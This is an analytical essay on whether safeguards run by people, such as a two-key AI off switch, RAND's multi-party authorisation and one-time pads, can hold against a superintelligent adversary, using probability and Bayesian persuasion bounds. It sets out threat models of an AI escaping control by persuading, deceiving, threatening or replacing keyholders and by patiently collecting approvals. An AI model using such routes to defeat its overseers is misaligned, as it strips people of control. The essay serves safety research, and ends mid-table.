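# The human substrate problem: can safeguards run by people hold against any level of intelligence?

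## Why every safeguard depends on people

The human substrate problem is an objection to the claim that a particular safeguard would hold against an adversary of any intelligence. The objection is that people carry out every such safeguard, so it can be no more reliable than they are against persuasion, deception and replacement. One person holds the key, another reads the rule and decides whether it applies, and a third hired them both. Defenders of the claim point out that no level of intelligence can override the laws of physics or the theorems of mathematics, and that a well-designed institution does not rely on any one member being clever. The claim matters most for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, because nobody can say in advance how capable such a system would be.

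Every safeguard depends on people, but how much follows from that is disputed. Much of the dispute comes from confusing "nobody has shown that this safeguard holds" with "this safeguard will fail".

### Security against any adversary

Call a safeguard capability-independent if its chance of failure stays below a stated limit however intelligent the adversary is. In symbols, there is a number ε, fixed in advance, such that

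P(failure | A) ≤ ε for every adversary A.

The definition requires a single number that covers every adversary, including those nobody has met yet. This is stricter than saying that each adversary, taken separately, might fail. A lock that stops 99.9% of burglars does not qualify, because that figure depends as much on the burglars as on the lock, and a better burglar might open it every time.

The definition allows the adversary any level of intelligence, but it has to fix what the adversary can reach. A vault may be perfectly safe from a genius who is on another continent and has no telephone. Any claim of capability-independence therefore depends on a list of the channels open to the adversary, and the claim may fail if the list is incomplete.

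The model for the idea comes from cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how secure a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower". A cipher has perfect secrecy if the probability the enemy gives to a message after intercepting the enciphered text (the posterior) always equals the probability the enemy gave it before seeing any evidence (the prior).

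For example, a general will send either "attack" or "wait", and the enemy thinks "attack" is 70% likely. The general and the receiver secretly tossed a fair coin beforehand. On heads the general sends the true word, and on tails the opposite one. If the enemy intercepts "wait", it could be a true "wait" after heads or a disguised "attack" after tails, so the posterior for "attack" is still (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7. The enemy's best guess is right 70% of the time, and no amount of thought can improve on that, so this limit meets the definition.

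The one-time pad extends the trick to messages of any length by combining the text with a random key of the same length, which the two sides use once and throw away. This takes a lot of key material, which is unavoidable because Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

Most ciphers in use have no guarantee against an attacker with enough computation. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, called a system unconditionally secure if it resists any attack, however much computation the attacker has, and computationally secure if it is protected only by the amount of computation an attack would take. In a puzzle that swaps each letter for another, their example XMD might stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of intelligence could determine which from those three letters alone. But Shannon estimated that about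 thirty letters of English leave only one sensible reading. Beyond that length, only the labour of finding that reading protects the message, and a more capable enemy finds it faster. The textbook *Cryptography* notes that an unconditionally secure scheme stays unbroken whatever advances are made in algorithms or computers.

Capability-independent safeguards exist, at least on paper, but they depend on people almost as soon as they are used. In Shannon's diagram of a secrecy system, the key travels to the receiver by a route "supposedly not interceptible, for example by messenger". The messenger is a person, as is whoever prints the one-time pads.

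During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers enciphered their telegrams with one-time pads. For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicate copies of the key on more than 35,000 pages and bound them into pads that were supposed to be unique. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), an official American history with documents, gives the reason as unknown. An American analyst found the duplication in autumn 1943, and over almost four decades Western codebreakers read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams. The mathematical guarantee of secrecy holds only if nobody uses the same key twice, and a printing office was responsible for meeting that condition. As far as anyone knows, no adversary was involved in the duplication, so the episode is evidence that a perfect cipher depends on people, but it is little evidence of how easily an adversary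 could push those people into a mistake.

### The argument in four steps

The objection extends the point from printing offices to institutional safeguards in general. These are safeguards that work through rules and official roles, such as a court order, a licensing agency, or a company's rule about who may approve what.

1. People execute, interpret, amend and staff every institutional safeguard.
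2. An adversary can sometimes persuade people, deceive them or replace them.
3. Nobody has proved a limit on how well a more capable adversary could do this.
4. So nobody has shown any institutional safeguard to be capability-independent.

Let q(A) be the probability that adversary A wins over, fools or replaces enough people to defeat the safeguard. The safeguard fails at least that often, so P(failure | A) ≥ q(A). Keeping the probability of failure below ε for every A therefore requires keeping q(A) below ε for every A, and by the third premise nobody knows how to do that.

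The first premise is close to true by definition, although software that enforces a rule without asking anyone is a candidate for an exception. The second covers three routes: persuasion, deception and selection. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Deception is causing someone to act on a false belief, even when they follow their instructions correctly. Selection is getting a compliant person into a post, or a resistant one out of it, without changing anyone's mind. Persuasion and deception overlap, since a lie can also persuade, but they call for different defences. A stubborn official is hard to persuade but may be very easy to deceive, because he will carry out a forged order to the letter. Neither stubbornness nor careful checking protects against selection, because an official who has these qualities can be replaced.

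Fraudsters of ordinary ability already use persuasion and deception. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* (hiblick, 2026) describes callers who play a recording of a screaming baby to rush a support technician, and intruders who pose as a senior manager to get past the employee guarding a room. The essay argues for software that gives each program only the authority its task requires, but concedes that this will not be enough while attackers can exploit the people involved. People who supervise AI systems also tend to trust them more than they should, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the thinking speed, expertise, attention and reliability of human operators put natural limits on which systems anyone could control, even in principle. Neither document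 claims that an adversary can exploit these weaknesses at will, but the weaknesses make it hard to assume that a human overseer will be as reliable against one system as against another.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. That premise is a claim about what people currently know, so a single theorem could overturn it. Existing theorems bound persuasion only under strong assumptions about the listener and the setting, and people have experience only with swindlers of human intelligence.

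### An off switch with two keys

Consider an off switch for an AI system in a data centre. A statute requires the operator to keep the switch working, forbids anyone to bypass it, and names two officials who must each turn a key to cut the power. The safeguard fails if the system keeps running when it ought to stop.

Requiring two keys protects against a rash or malicious shutdown, since a wrongdoer would need both officials. But an adversary that wants the system to stay on needs only one of them to refuse. The designer can reverse the rule so that the power goes off automatically unless both officials renew their consent every day, and then the adversary has to win over both. In either version, people other than the officials could also defeat the switch. The table lists everyone who could, with an example for each route by which an adversary might reach them.

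| Who | What they could do | Persuasion | Deception | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two officials | Decline to turn a key | One comes to think a shutdown would cost lives | One reads a forged report that all is well | A compliant successor takes the post |
| Their supervisors | Order a delay, or suspend an official | They accept a case for waiting | They act on a false accusation | A new chief dislikes interruptions |
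| Technicians | Leave the switch disconnected | They agree to skip a test | They fit a sabotaged part that looks genuine | The contractor sends different staff |
| Those who appoint the officials | Choose someone who will never turn the key | They come to value other qualities | They believe a false record of service | Their own posts change hands |
| Legislators | Repeal or weaken the statute | They accept that the law is out of date | They vote on false testimony | They lose their seats |
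| Judges | Suspend the statute or read it narrowly | They accept a legal argument | They rule on fabricated evidence | New appointments change the bench |
| Voters | Elect legislators who favour repeal | A campaign wins them over | False news misleads them | Barely: nobody appoints the electorate, though legislators decide who may vote |

The rows of the table differ a good deal in speed and visibility. An official can refuse in a minute without giving a reason, while a repeal takes months and gives opponents time to read the bill. An adversary in a hurry would presumably start at the top of the table. A patient one might prefer the bottom half, where success would look like ordinary politics and might even be ordinary politics. Persuasion includes honest argument, and a legislature that repeals a law because someone gave it good reasons is doing its job. This route is hard to close because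 making a statute impossible to amend would protect it from legislators under an adversary's influence but also prevent legislators from correcting its mistakes.

The designer also cannot simply isolate the officials from the adversarial system, because they have to know what it is doing to judge whether it should stop. They learn this from instruments, logs and analysts' reports, some of which the system may be able to influence. Withholding all information would protect the officials from persuasion but leave them unable to make that judgment.

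The safeguards in the table often work as layers of defence, with the supervisor catching the official's error and the court catching the supervisor's. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that these layers would stay as strong against a much more capable party. The paper examines six requirements for anyone who governs, including that the governed can hold the governor to account, contest its decisions and shut it down. Rost argues that these work as separate checks as long as the two sides have roughly comparable minds, but begin to fail together when the gap becomes radical, because each relies on the same capacity to oversee the stronger party. The argument is conceptual, without measurements, and concerns a superintelligence with a mandate to govern rather than one trying to defeat a switch. It applies to the safeguards in the table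 to the extent that the official, the supervisor and the judge would all have to see through the same deception.

### Who guards the guardians

The worry is older than computers. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Plato had taken the opposite view about 500 years earlier in the *Republic*, where the character Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted the two views in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture for work on the design of economic rules, and tried to say when enforcement can succeed.

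Hurwicz argues that a set of rules describes a legal game, while people play the "true game", which also contains every illegal move open to them. A rule works if the illegal moves turn out less attractive than the legal ones. Guards have to make them less attractive, but those guards need second-level guards, who need guards in turn. This is Juvenal's regress, and Hurwicz notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

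Hurwicz thought the regress could stop. Some enforcement is purely physical, like the devices in car parks that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction and have the standing to keep others in line. He called them intervenors and thought they were rare but did exist. Where officials and their supervisors are both corrupt, voters can act as a third level by voting the supervisors out. Self-interest can also motivate enforcement. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until higher judicial officials, who had careers to advance, set up a sting and had the culprits arrested. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the first watching the treasure and the third guard, the second watching the first, and the third watching the second. He concluded that bad outcomes are logically possible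 but that enforcement is "not always impossible".

This seems right as an answer to Juvenal, and it rules out the idea that human enforcement must logically collapse. It helps less against an adversary much more capable than the guards. The guardians in the lecture fail through corruption, so the remedies work on their motives. But an intervenor of perfect integrity can still act on a forged document, and voters punish only the misconduct they hear about. Hurwicz says the circle of guards succeeds if watching someone is enough to make them behave truthfully, which a skilled deceiver would put in doubt. Even the tyre-slashing device needs people to install it and leave it in place. The worry took a more direct form in the AI-safety literature in 2002, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper over text chat to release it. He called the results of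 these games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### From "could" to "will"

The four-step argument ends in the weak conclusion that nobody has shown any institutional safeguard to work regardless of how capable the adversary is. The strong conclusion is that all of them will fail against a capable enough adversary. People usually argue for it by starting from an idea that is plausible in itself, that for each person there is something that would persuade them.

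Even if some message would persuade each person, it does not follow that an adversary with limited access can persuade everyone it needs, in time and unnoticed. The message may be different every time, may take a year of friendship to deliver, and may work only in a week when the person is exhausted or in debt. The adversary has to find each message, have a channel for it, and finish before the decision is due. It also needs every target to keep quiet, since one failed attempt mentioned to a colleague may put everyone else on guard. Similarly, a burglar with three tries will usually fail to open a combination lock, even though some number opens it. But an adversary has more to go on than a burglar guessing a random combination, because people have habits, histories and published opinions.

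Prison guards rarely let anyone go voluntarily, even when the prisoner is more intelligent than the guard, as the online essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* observes. This is some evidence that a modest edge in intelligence is not enough to talk one's way out. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, since every prisoner is human and a guard who opens the door also has to explain himself to colleagues and superiors. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, treats humans as "side channels" around a security protocol, and likewise holds that persuasion is not certain to work and that attempting it risks detection.

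Failure may well not be assured, but that is a weaker property than capability-independence. The chance of failure could be below 1 for every adversary and still approach 1 as adversaries improve, in which case no single bound ε below 1 covers them all. Anyone who claims that a safeguard holds against any intelligence must therefore give a value for ε and prove that it covers every adversary. Anyone who claims that all such safeguards will fail must also explain how an adversary with the access it would really have could reach enough people.

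A safeguard can be well worth having even if it falls short of capability-independence. Most of the encryption in daily use is secure only because breaking it would take too much computation. Cryptographers can at least put a figure on that computation, and Diffie and Hellman give 10 to the power of 100 instructions as an example of an infeasible amount. No comparable figure exists for a keyholder, the person whose consent or action a protected step requires. Nobody can say how many hours of conversation, or how good a forgery, it would take to sway one of the two officials at the switch, or how quickly the effort needed falls as the adversary becomes more capable.

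## RAND's proposal to require several people to agree

If nobody can say how much effort it would take to sway one keyholder, a designer can at least avoid relying on just one. Under multi-party authorisation, several people must each approve an action before it takes effect, so an adversary has to persuade or fool all of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommended such controls in 2025, in a wider proposal for defending against superintelligent AI. They wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security. The proposal is probably the strongest case that some safeguards could keep working however intelligent AI becomes, because it relies on physics and mathematics where possible and treats people as a weak point from the start.

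### Starting from limits

The method comes from security engineering, the discipline of building systems that keep working while someone tries to break them. Security engineers work with four components. Primitives are basic building blocks grounded in physics or mathematics, and protocols define how they interact. Practices add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, and a threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do. For the off switch with two keys, the primitive might be that a computer cannot run without electricity. The protocol would be the rule about who turns which key. The practices would include regular tests and a duty roster, and the threat model would list every way the AI system could reach the people involved.

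Engineers use a threat model to decide what to defend against. They can plan for a superintelligence that might read every key on a networked computer, but they can do little about one that might do anything at all. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore want to treat superintelligence as an attacker that is "extraordinarily capable but still bounded". They take the bounds from computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. Some calculations need more steps than any computer could carry out, a message cannot reveal information it does not contain, and moving matter takes time and energy.

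In an example of the method, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. At first AIvan can discover stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob add layers of defence as AIvan's assumed abilities grow, and each layer still requires people to do some of the work.

| Layer | What AIvan loses | Kind of limit | What people still have to do |
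|---|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | A network route to the keys | Physical | Keep the storage disconnected |
| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Stray signals from the equipment | Physical | Close the door and carry no transmitter inside |
| Post-quantum algorithms, ciphers designed to resist quantum computers | The known shortcuts for breaking older ciphers | Computational | Choose sound software and install it correctly |
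| A one-time pad made from true randomness | Any benefit from computation | Information-theoretic | Make, deliver, guard and destroy the pads |

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that absolute protection may be impossible. They say that the layers would make AIvan use up time, computation or energy and give the defenders more chances to notice the attack. This is a claim about delay, so it doesn't need a bound that covers every adversary. In places the full paper goes further, suggesting that many existing safeguards against people obtaining information might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. That is close to claiming that the safeguards work however capable the AI is, which needs much more support. *Planning and Preparedness*, from RAND's own centre for the study of advanced AI, lists as an open question what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

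### The computational limits after 2026

Post-quantum algorithms are secure only if certain calculations are hard, and in 2026 AI models overturned several long-standing beliefs about which calculations are hard. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable meets every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n, so that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

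In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^(n × log log n / √(log n)),

up to a constant in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic had the same result independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in the course of writing 14 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text.

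The new algorithm is of little direct use to a codebreaker. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction equals 1 for a puzzle with 65,536 variables, so the method takes about as long as trying every choice. The fraction falls to one half only at 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use for such puzzles.

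The refutation matters more because it casts doubt on the evidence for such limits. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), one of the two bloggers published a note from about two years earlier that gave reasons to believe two other conjectures about hard problems. One problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest routes between all points in a network. For both, the first reason was that many people had looked for a substantially faster algorithm and failed, which the note called "not mathematical evidence". By the time the note appeared, AI-generated proofs had refuted both conjectures. Decades of failed attempts show how hard a problem is for human mathematicians, but a superintelligent adversary is by assumption much better than they are. Computational limits therefore face much the same difficulty as human keyholders, because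 the absence of a successful attack so far does not rule out future ones.

Some computational limits may well be real. The largest open question is whether P equals NP, or whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), another post on the blog, advises readers not to expect AI to settle this soon. But even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that today's ciphers are safe. Recht (2026) explained in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, depends on a different question. For the widely used RSA system, that question is whether anyone can quickly factor a large number into primes.

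On 30 November, Recht wrote that he saw almost no evidence that public-key encryption was insecure. Five days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency, on its own, had described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information on 2 December, while three American agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

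The layer that Alice and Bob use has survived so far. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's choice of algorithms. But the algorithms are still not a capability-independent safeguard, because people trust them for having survived repeated attempts to break them, which is the reason the two companies give for trusting any cryptography.

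The online essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises a more general objection to relying on complexity. It argues that critics who infer from complexity theory that AI will be weak overlook additional resources, constant factors in running times, and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. RAND does not make that inference, but part of the objection still applies to its proposal. The difficulty of a calculation constrains an adversary only if the adversary has to perform it, and stealing a key is usually easier than computing it.

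None of this affects the one-time pad, because there is no calculation to speed up. Suppose AIvan intercepts five enciphered letters. There are 26^5, or 11,881,376, possible five-letter keys, and each turns the intercepted text into a different five-letter string. If AIvan could try every key instantly, it would get a list of every possible five-letter string. "North" and "south" would appear once each, and AIvan couldn't tell which one Alice sent, even with a proof that P equals NP. But people still have to make and guard the pads, so AIvan's best target at this layer is a person.

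### How much safety extra people add

Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply the term "side channel" to people. It comes from cryptography, where it means a way of getting at a secret without defeating the mathematics, such as measuring how much power a chip draws while it handles the key. They think persuasion is already risky for an AI, and that requiring several people to act would make it riskier. In the full paper, they conclude that this requirement can reliably make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small.

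Under favourable assumptions, requiring several people to agree makes it very unlikely that an adversary will succeed. Suppose that five people must all approve an action, and that each would yield to the adversary with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that all five yield is 0.1^5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. But the probability of 0.1 depends on the adversary as well as the people, and a more capable adversary would raise it. The next table shows how the chance that all five yield changes as that probability rises.

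| Chance that one person yields | Chance that all five yield | People needed for a total of 0.00001 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1,146 |

If an adversary's probability of persuading each person is fixed below 1, requiring enough people to agree will bring the probability of persuading them all under any target. But a designer has to choose the number of people before meeting the adversary. To promise that 17 people are enough against every adversary, the designer must know that no adversary could push the probability for each person much above 0.5, and nobody has proved a limit of that kind. Multi-party authorisation can make a limit on individual persuasion much stronger, but only if that limit already exists.

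Real organisations seldom require everyone to agree, because people fall ill, resign and lose their keys. They often use a threshold scheme instead, in which any k of n keyholders can act. If any three of seven keyholders are enough, and each would yield with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three yield is

1 − (0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 + 21 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^5) ≈ 0.026.

The adversary has a 2.6% chance of success when any three of seven people are enough, compared with 0.1% when three named people must all agree. The chance is higher because seven people can form 35 different trios, and the adversary needs only one of them.

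However, an adversary would find it much harder to block an action under the threshold scheme, because five of the seven people would have to refuse. If each refuses with probability 0.1, this happens about 0.02% of the time. When three named people must all agree, a single refusal blocks the action, and at least one of them refuses 27% of the time. The right scheme therefore depends on what the adversary wants. With the two-key off switch, a system that wants to stay on needs only one refusal, which it would get 19% of the time on the same assumption.

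### When one cause moves everyone

The calculations so far assume that each person yields or resists independently. That is reasonable if the adversary has to find a separate argument for each of them, and unreasonable if they all read the same report. Suppose that one false document has a probability of 0.01 of moving all five people at once, and that otherwise they behave as before. The chance that all five yield is then

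0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01.

This is about a thousand times the figure for independent people, and almost all of it comes from the document. Doubling the number of people to ten leaves the total at 0.01, because the new people read the same document. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The remedy is to give keyholders different evidence. If some rely on one set of instruments and the rest on another, and the adversary has a 0.01 probability of falsifying each set, the probability of falsifying both is 0.0001, as long as the sets are independent. They may not be if the same contractor maintains both, or if both send their readings to the same computer.

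Uncertainty about the adversary's ability also acts as a common cause, and using different instruments does not remove it. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the adversary is highly skilled and each person yields with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that it is not and each yields with probability of about 0.011. Averaged over the two cases, each person yields with probability 0.1. But the chance that all five yield is 0.1 × 0.9^5, or about 6%, because a highly skilled adversary is skilled against all of them. A designer who multiplied the averages would get 0.001%. This may be the most serious error in planning for superintelligence, because nobody knows the adversary's ability in advance.

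The joint weakening of checks that Rost predicts is an institutional version of common-cause failure. Central banks are a useful example. A legislature can hold a central bank to account by requiring it to publish its minutes, questioning its officials in committee, and replacing its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions and can still lose its governor. But they all work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. If a far more capable system held the bank's powers, legislators might be unable to judge either its explanations or its results, and every check would weaken at the same time. Adding another committee might then provide little extra protection, like adding another reader of the same document in the example with five people.

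Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and the ability of the governed to contest decisions all depend on understanding the stronger party. The ability to shut the system down, the limits on its scope and the resilience of the wider institutions run into trouble for separate reasons. This leaves room for checks that require no judgement of the system's reasoning, such as a permission that lapses every evening. Rost also suggests that several AI systems checking one another might help. The argument would be stronger with evidence of how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability grows, since most of the checks might still work against an adversary somewhat more capable than its overseers.

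### Patience and reporting

An adversary may have more than one try. Suppose it approaches all five keyholders once a month for a year, and each has a 10% chance of approving each time. If all five must approve on the same day, the adversary's chance of succeeding during the year is about 12 × 0.00001, or 0.00012. But if approvals stay valid, it can collect them one at a time. The chance that a particular keyholder has approved by the end of the year is then 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, and the chance that all five have is 19%. Making approvals expire therefore helps more than adding several keyholders. It helps less against forged documents. If the adversary uses a new forgery each month, and each has a 1% chance of persuading all five keyholders at once, the chance that at least one works during the year is 11%.

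Vermeer and Heitzenrater's point about detection matters most against a patient adversary. Let p be the chance that a person yields to an approach and r the chance that the person reports it, and suppose that a single report ends the whole attempt. Otherwise the adversary simply tries again. The chance that a given person yields before reporting is p / (p + r), so the chance of winning over n people is

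(p / (p + r))^n.

With p = 0.1, r = 0.2 and five people, the adversary's chance of success is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%, however many attempts it has time for. Without reporting, r is zero and the formula gives 1, so a sufficiently patient adversary always succeeds if approvals stay valid. Adding people therefore protects against a patient adversary only if some of them are likely to report an attempt.

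But the formula depends on the ratio of p to r, and a better adversary could change both. An official who accepts a forged order has no reason to report it, and neither does someone who has just heard what seems to be a good argument from a colleague. If p rises to 0.5 and r falls to 0.01, the chance of winning over all five is 91%. The formula also assumes that a person responds to the tenth approach as they did to the first, although some people would grow suspicious and others would grow tired.

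### Objections and concessions

Critics of the RAND proposal point out that human attackers have already beaten many of its safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm, reached an Iranian nuclear facility across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. An attacker can defeat a Faraday cage by persuading a technician to open it, or a cipher by getting the keyholder to hand over the key. The critics conclude that nobody should expect these safeguards to hold against a superintelligence by default. This seems right as an answer to the bolder suggestion that existing safeguards might be enough. It is a weaker objection to the modest version of the proposal, which is based on the expectation that layers will fail and is meant to make each failure slow and noticeable.

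The critics also doubt that anyone could apply the method widely enough. Alice and Bob are protecting one message, whereas a country would have to protect its weapons, power stations, food, water and self-driving cars, among much else. Reviewing the security of all this might take years, and there would be time only if AI improved slowly. An AI could also frighten people instead of fooling them, by killing a small part of the population and threatening the rest. Such a threat would be a particularly bad common cause, because it would reach every keyholder on the same day and careful checking would only confirm that it was real.

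Even so, the critics accept that nobody can yet rule the approach out for every threat model, and they think its treatment of persuasion is stronger than its list of technical safeguards. They also think that defences at the point of harm, unlike safeguards inside an AI company, would work against a system that a criminal or a government had deliberately misused, and against models that anyone can download and modify.

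The critics are unsure whether a chain of people could make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small, but they would be glad if it could. They would like governments to lengthen the chain of people an AI would have to convince, let fewer people near the most dangerous weapons, and track how well AI systems can manipulate people. Such tracking would replace the assumed 0.1 with a measured figure for existing systems, although a later system could exceed it.

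## What theory says about the limits of persuasion

Unlike a measurement, a theorem could cover every adversary, and economists have one that comes close. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how often one person can get another to act by choosing what evidence she sees. The listener in their model draws correct conclusions from the evidence and knows that the persuader chose it to influence her. The answer does not depend on the persuader's intelligence. Tadepalli, an economist, applies the model to worries about persuasive AI in an online post also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, and describes it as a model of someone who has to learn from a biased expert. An official who must judge an AI system partly from the system's own reports is in a similar position.

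### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he uncovers the whole truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants.

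The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, but a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

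No investigation can do better than 60%, because a correct reasoner's posteriors must average to her prior. Here they are 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicted 70% of the time, with a posterior of at least 0.5 each time, the average would be at least 0.35, so she would be expecting the evidence to make her more suspicious than she is now. In general, someone with prior p who acts only at probability t or above will act with probability at most

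p / t.

The prosecutor's investigation is designed to produce as many convictions as possible, so the defendants the judge acquits are certainly innocent, and she is only barely willing to convict the rest. She gets no benefit from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

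Having to report honestly helps the prosecutor, because it makes his evidence credible. If he could lie, a judge who made the right allowance for lies would discount what he said. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same listener, including forms that let him lie or keep quiet.

### A keyholder who is hard to convince

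Suppose a keyholder controls whether an AI system may leave an isolated computer. She thinks there is a 1% chance that release is warranted, and she will allow it only if that chance rises to 90%. The best choice of evidence would get the system released in 0.01 / 0.9 = 1.11% of cases.

In a million such cases, release would be warranted in 10,000. The best possible strategy gets the system released in all of those and in 1,111 of the other 990,000. One release in ten is then a mistake, which is the error rate implied by acting at 90% confidence. The chance of an unwarranted release is therefore at most 0.11%.

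The same figure follows from the keyholder's odds, and this derivation will be useful below. She starts with odds of 1 to 99 and needs odds of 9 to 1, so she needs evidence that is 9 × 99 = 891 times as likely to appear when release is warranted as when it is not. Such evidence can appear in at most one in 891 of the unwarranted cases, or 0.112%. This is the upper limit on the chance of release for a system that already knows its release is unwarranted.

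| Prior | Probability needed to act | Highest chance of acting | Highest chance of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the judge) | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 11.1% | 1.11% |
| 1% (the keyholder) | 90% | 1.11% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Demanding 99% instead of 90% cuts the mistakes by a factor of about eleven and hardly affects the warranted releases.

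This bound supplies the limit on individual persuasion that RAND's multi-party authorisation needs. If two keyholders rely on separate evidence, and the two sets of evidence are independent whenever release is unwarranted, the chance that both approve an unwarranted release is at most (1/891)², or about 1 in 800,000.

### Why more messages do not help

An adversary that fails once can try again, choosing each new message based on how the keyholder responded to the last. This gives it no advantage against a correct reasoner. The proof uses a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity never falls below zero and does not rise on average from one step to the next, the probability that it ever reaches a level x is at most its starting value divided by x.

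The keyholder's belief is a quantity of this kind. It cannot fall below zero, and if she expected tomorrow's message to raise it on average, she should already have raised it today. It starts at 0.01, so the probability that it ever reaches 0.9 is at most 0.01 / 0.9, the same 1.11% as before, no matter how many messages she receives.

*Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) gives a short proof. Applied to the keyholder, it assumes that she stops reading as soon as her belief reaches 0.9. Her belief when she stops, or in the long run if she never does, averages at most 0.01. If r is the probability that she ever reaches 0.9, those cases contribute at least 0.9r to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So 0.9r is at most 0.01, which means r is at most 1/90. Likewise, a gambler who enters a fair casino with one dollar has at most a 1 in 90 chance of leaving with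 90 dollars, however he varies his bets.

For example, an adversary could try to convince her in two stages. The first message has a 1 in 10 chance of raising her belief from 1% to 10%, and otherwise lowers it to zero. The second has a 1 in 9 chance of raising it from 10% to 90%, and otherwise lowers it to zero. The chance that both succeed is 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90, or 1.11% again. A correct reasoner becomes more sceptical after each failed attempt, whereas the keyholders in the earlier calculation had the same 10% chance of yielding every month, which made them much easier targets.

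Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, likewise explains that a real prosecutor gains nothing from being able to order more tests after seeing the first results, because he could have written that plan into the original investigation.

### Four conditions

The 0.11% limit holds against every adversary only if the keyholder updates correctly, understands how the evidence reached her, starts from a sound prior, and keeps the same goals and payoffs throughout. Under those conditions she would be a capability-independent safeguard, but an adversary can try to undermine the conditions instead of working on her belief.

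| What the adversary does | Condition it breaks | Effect on the calculation |
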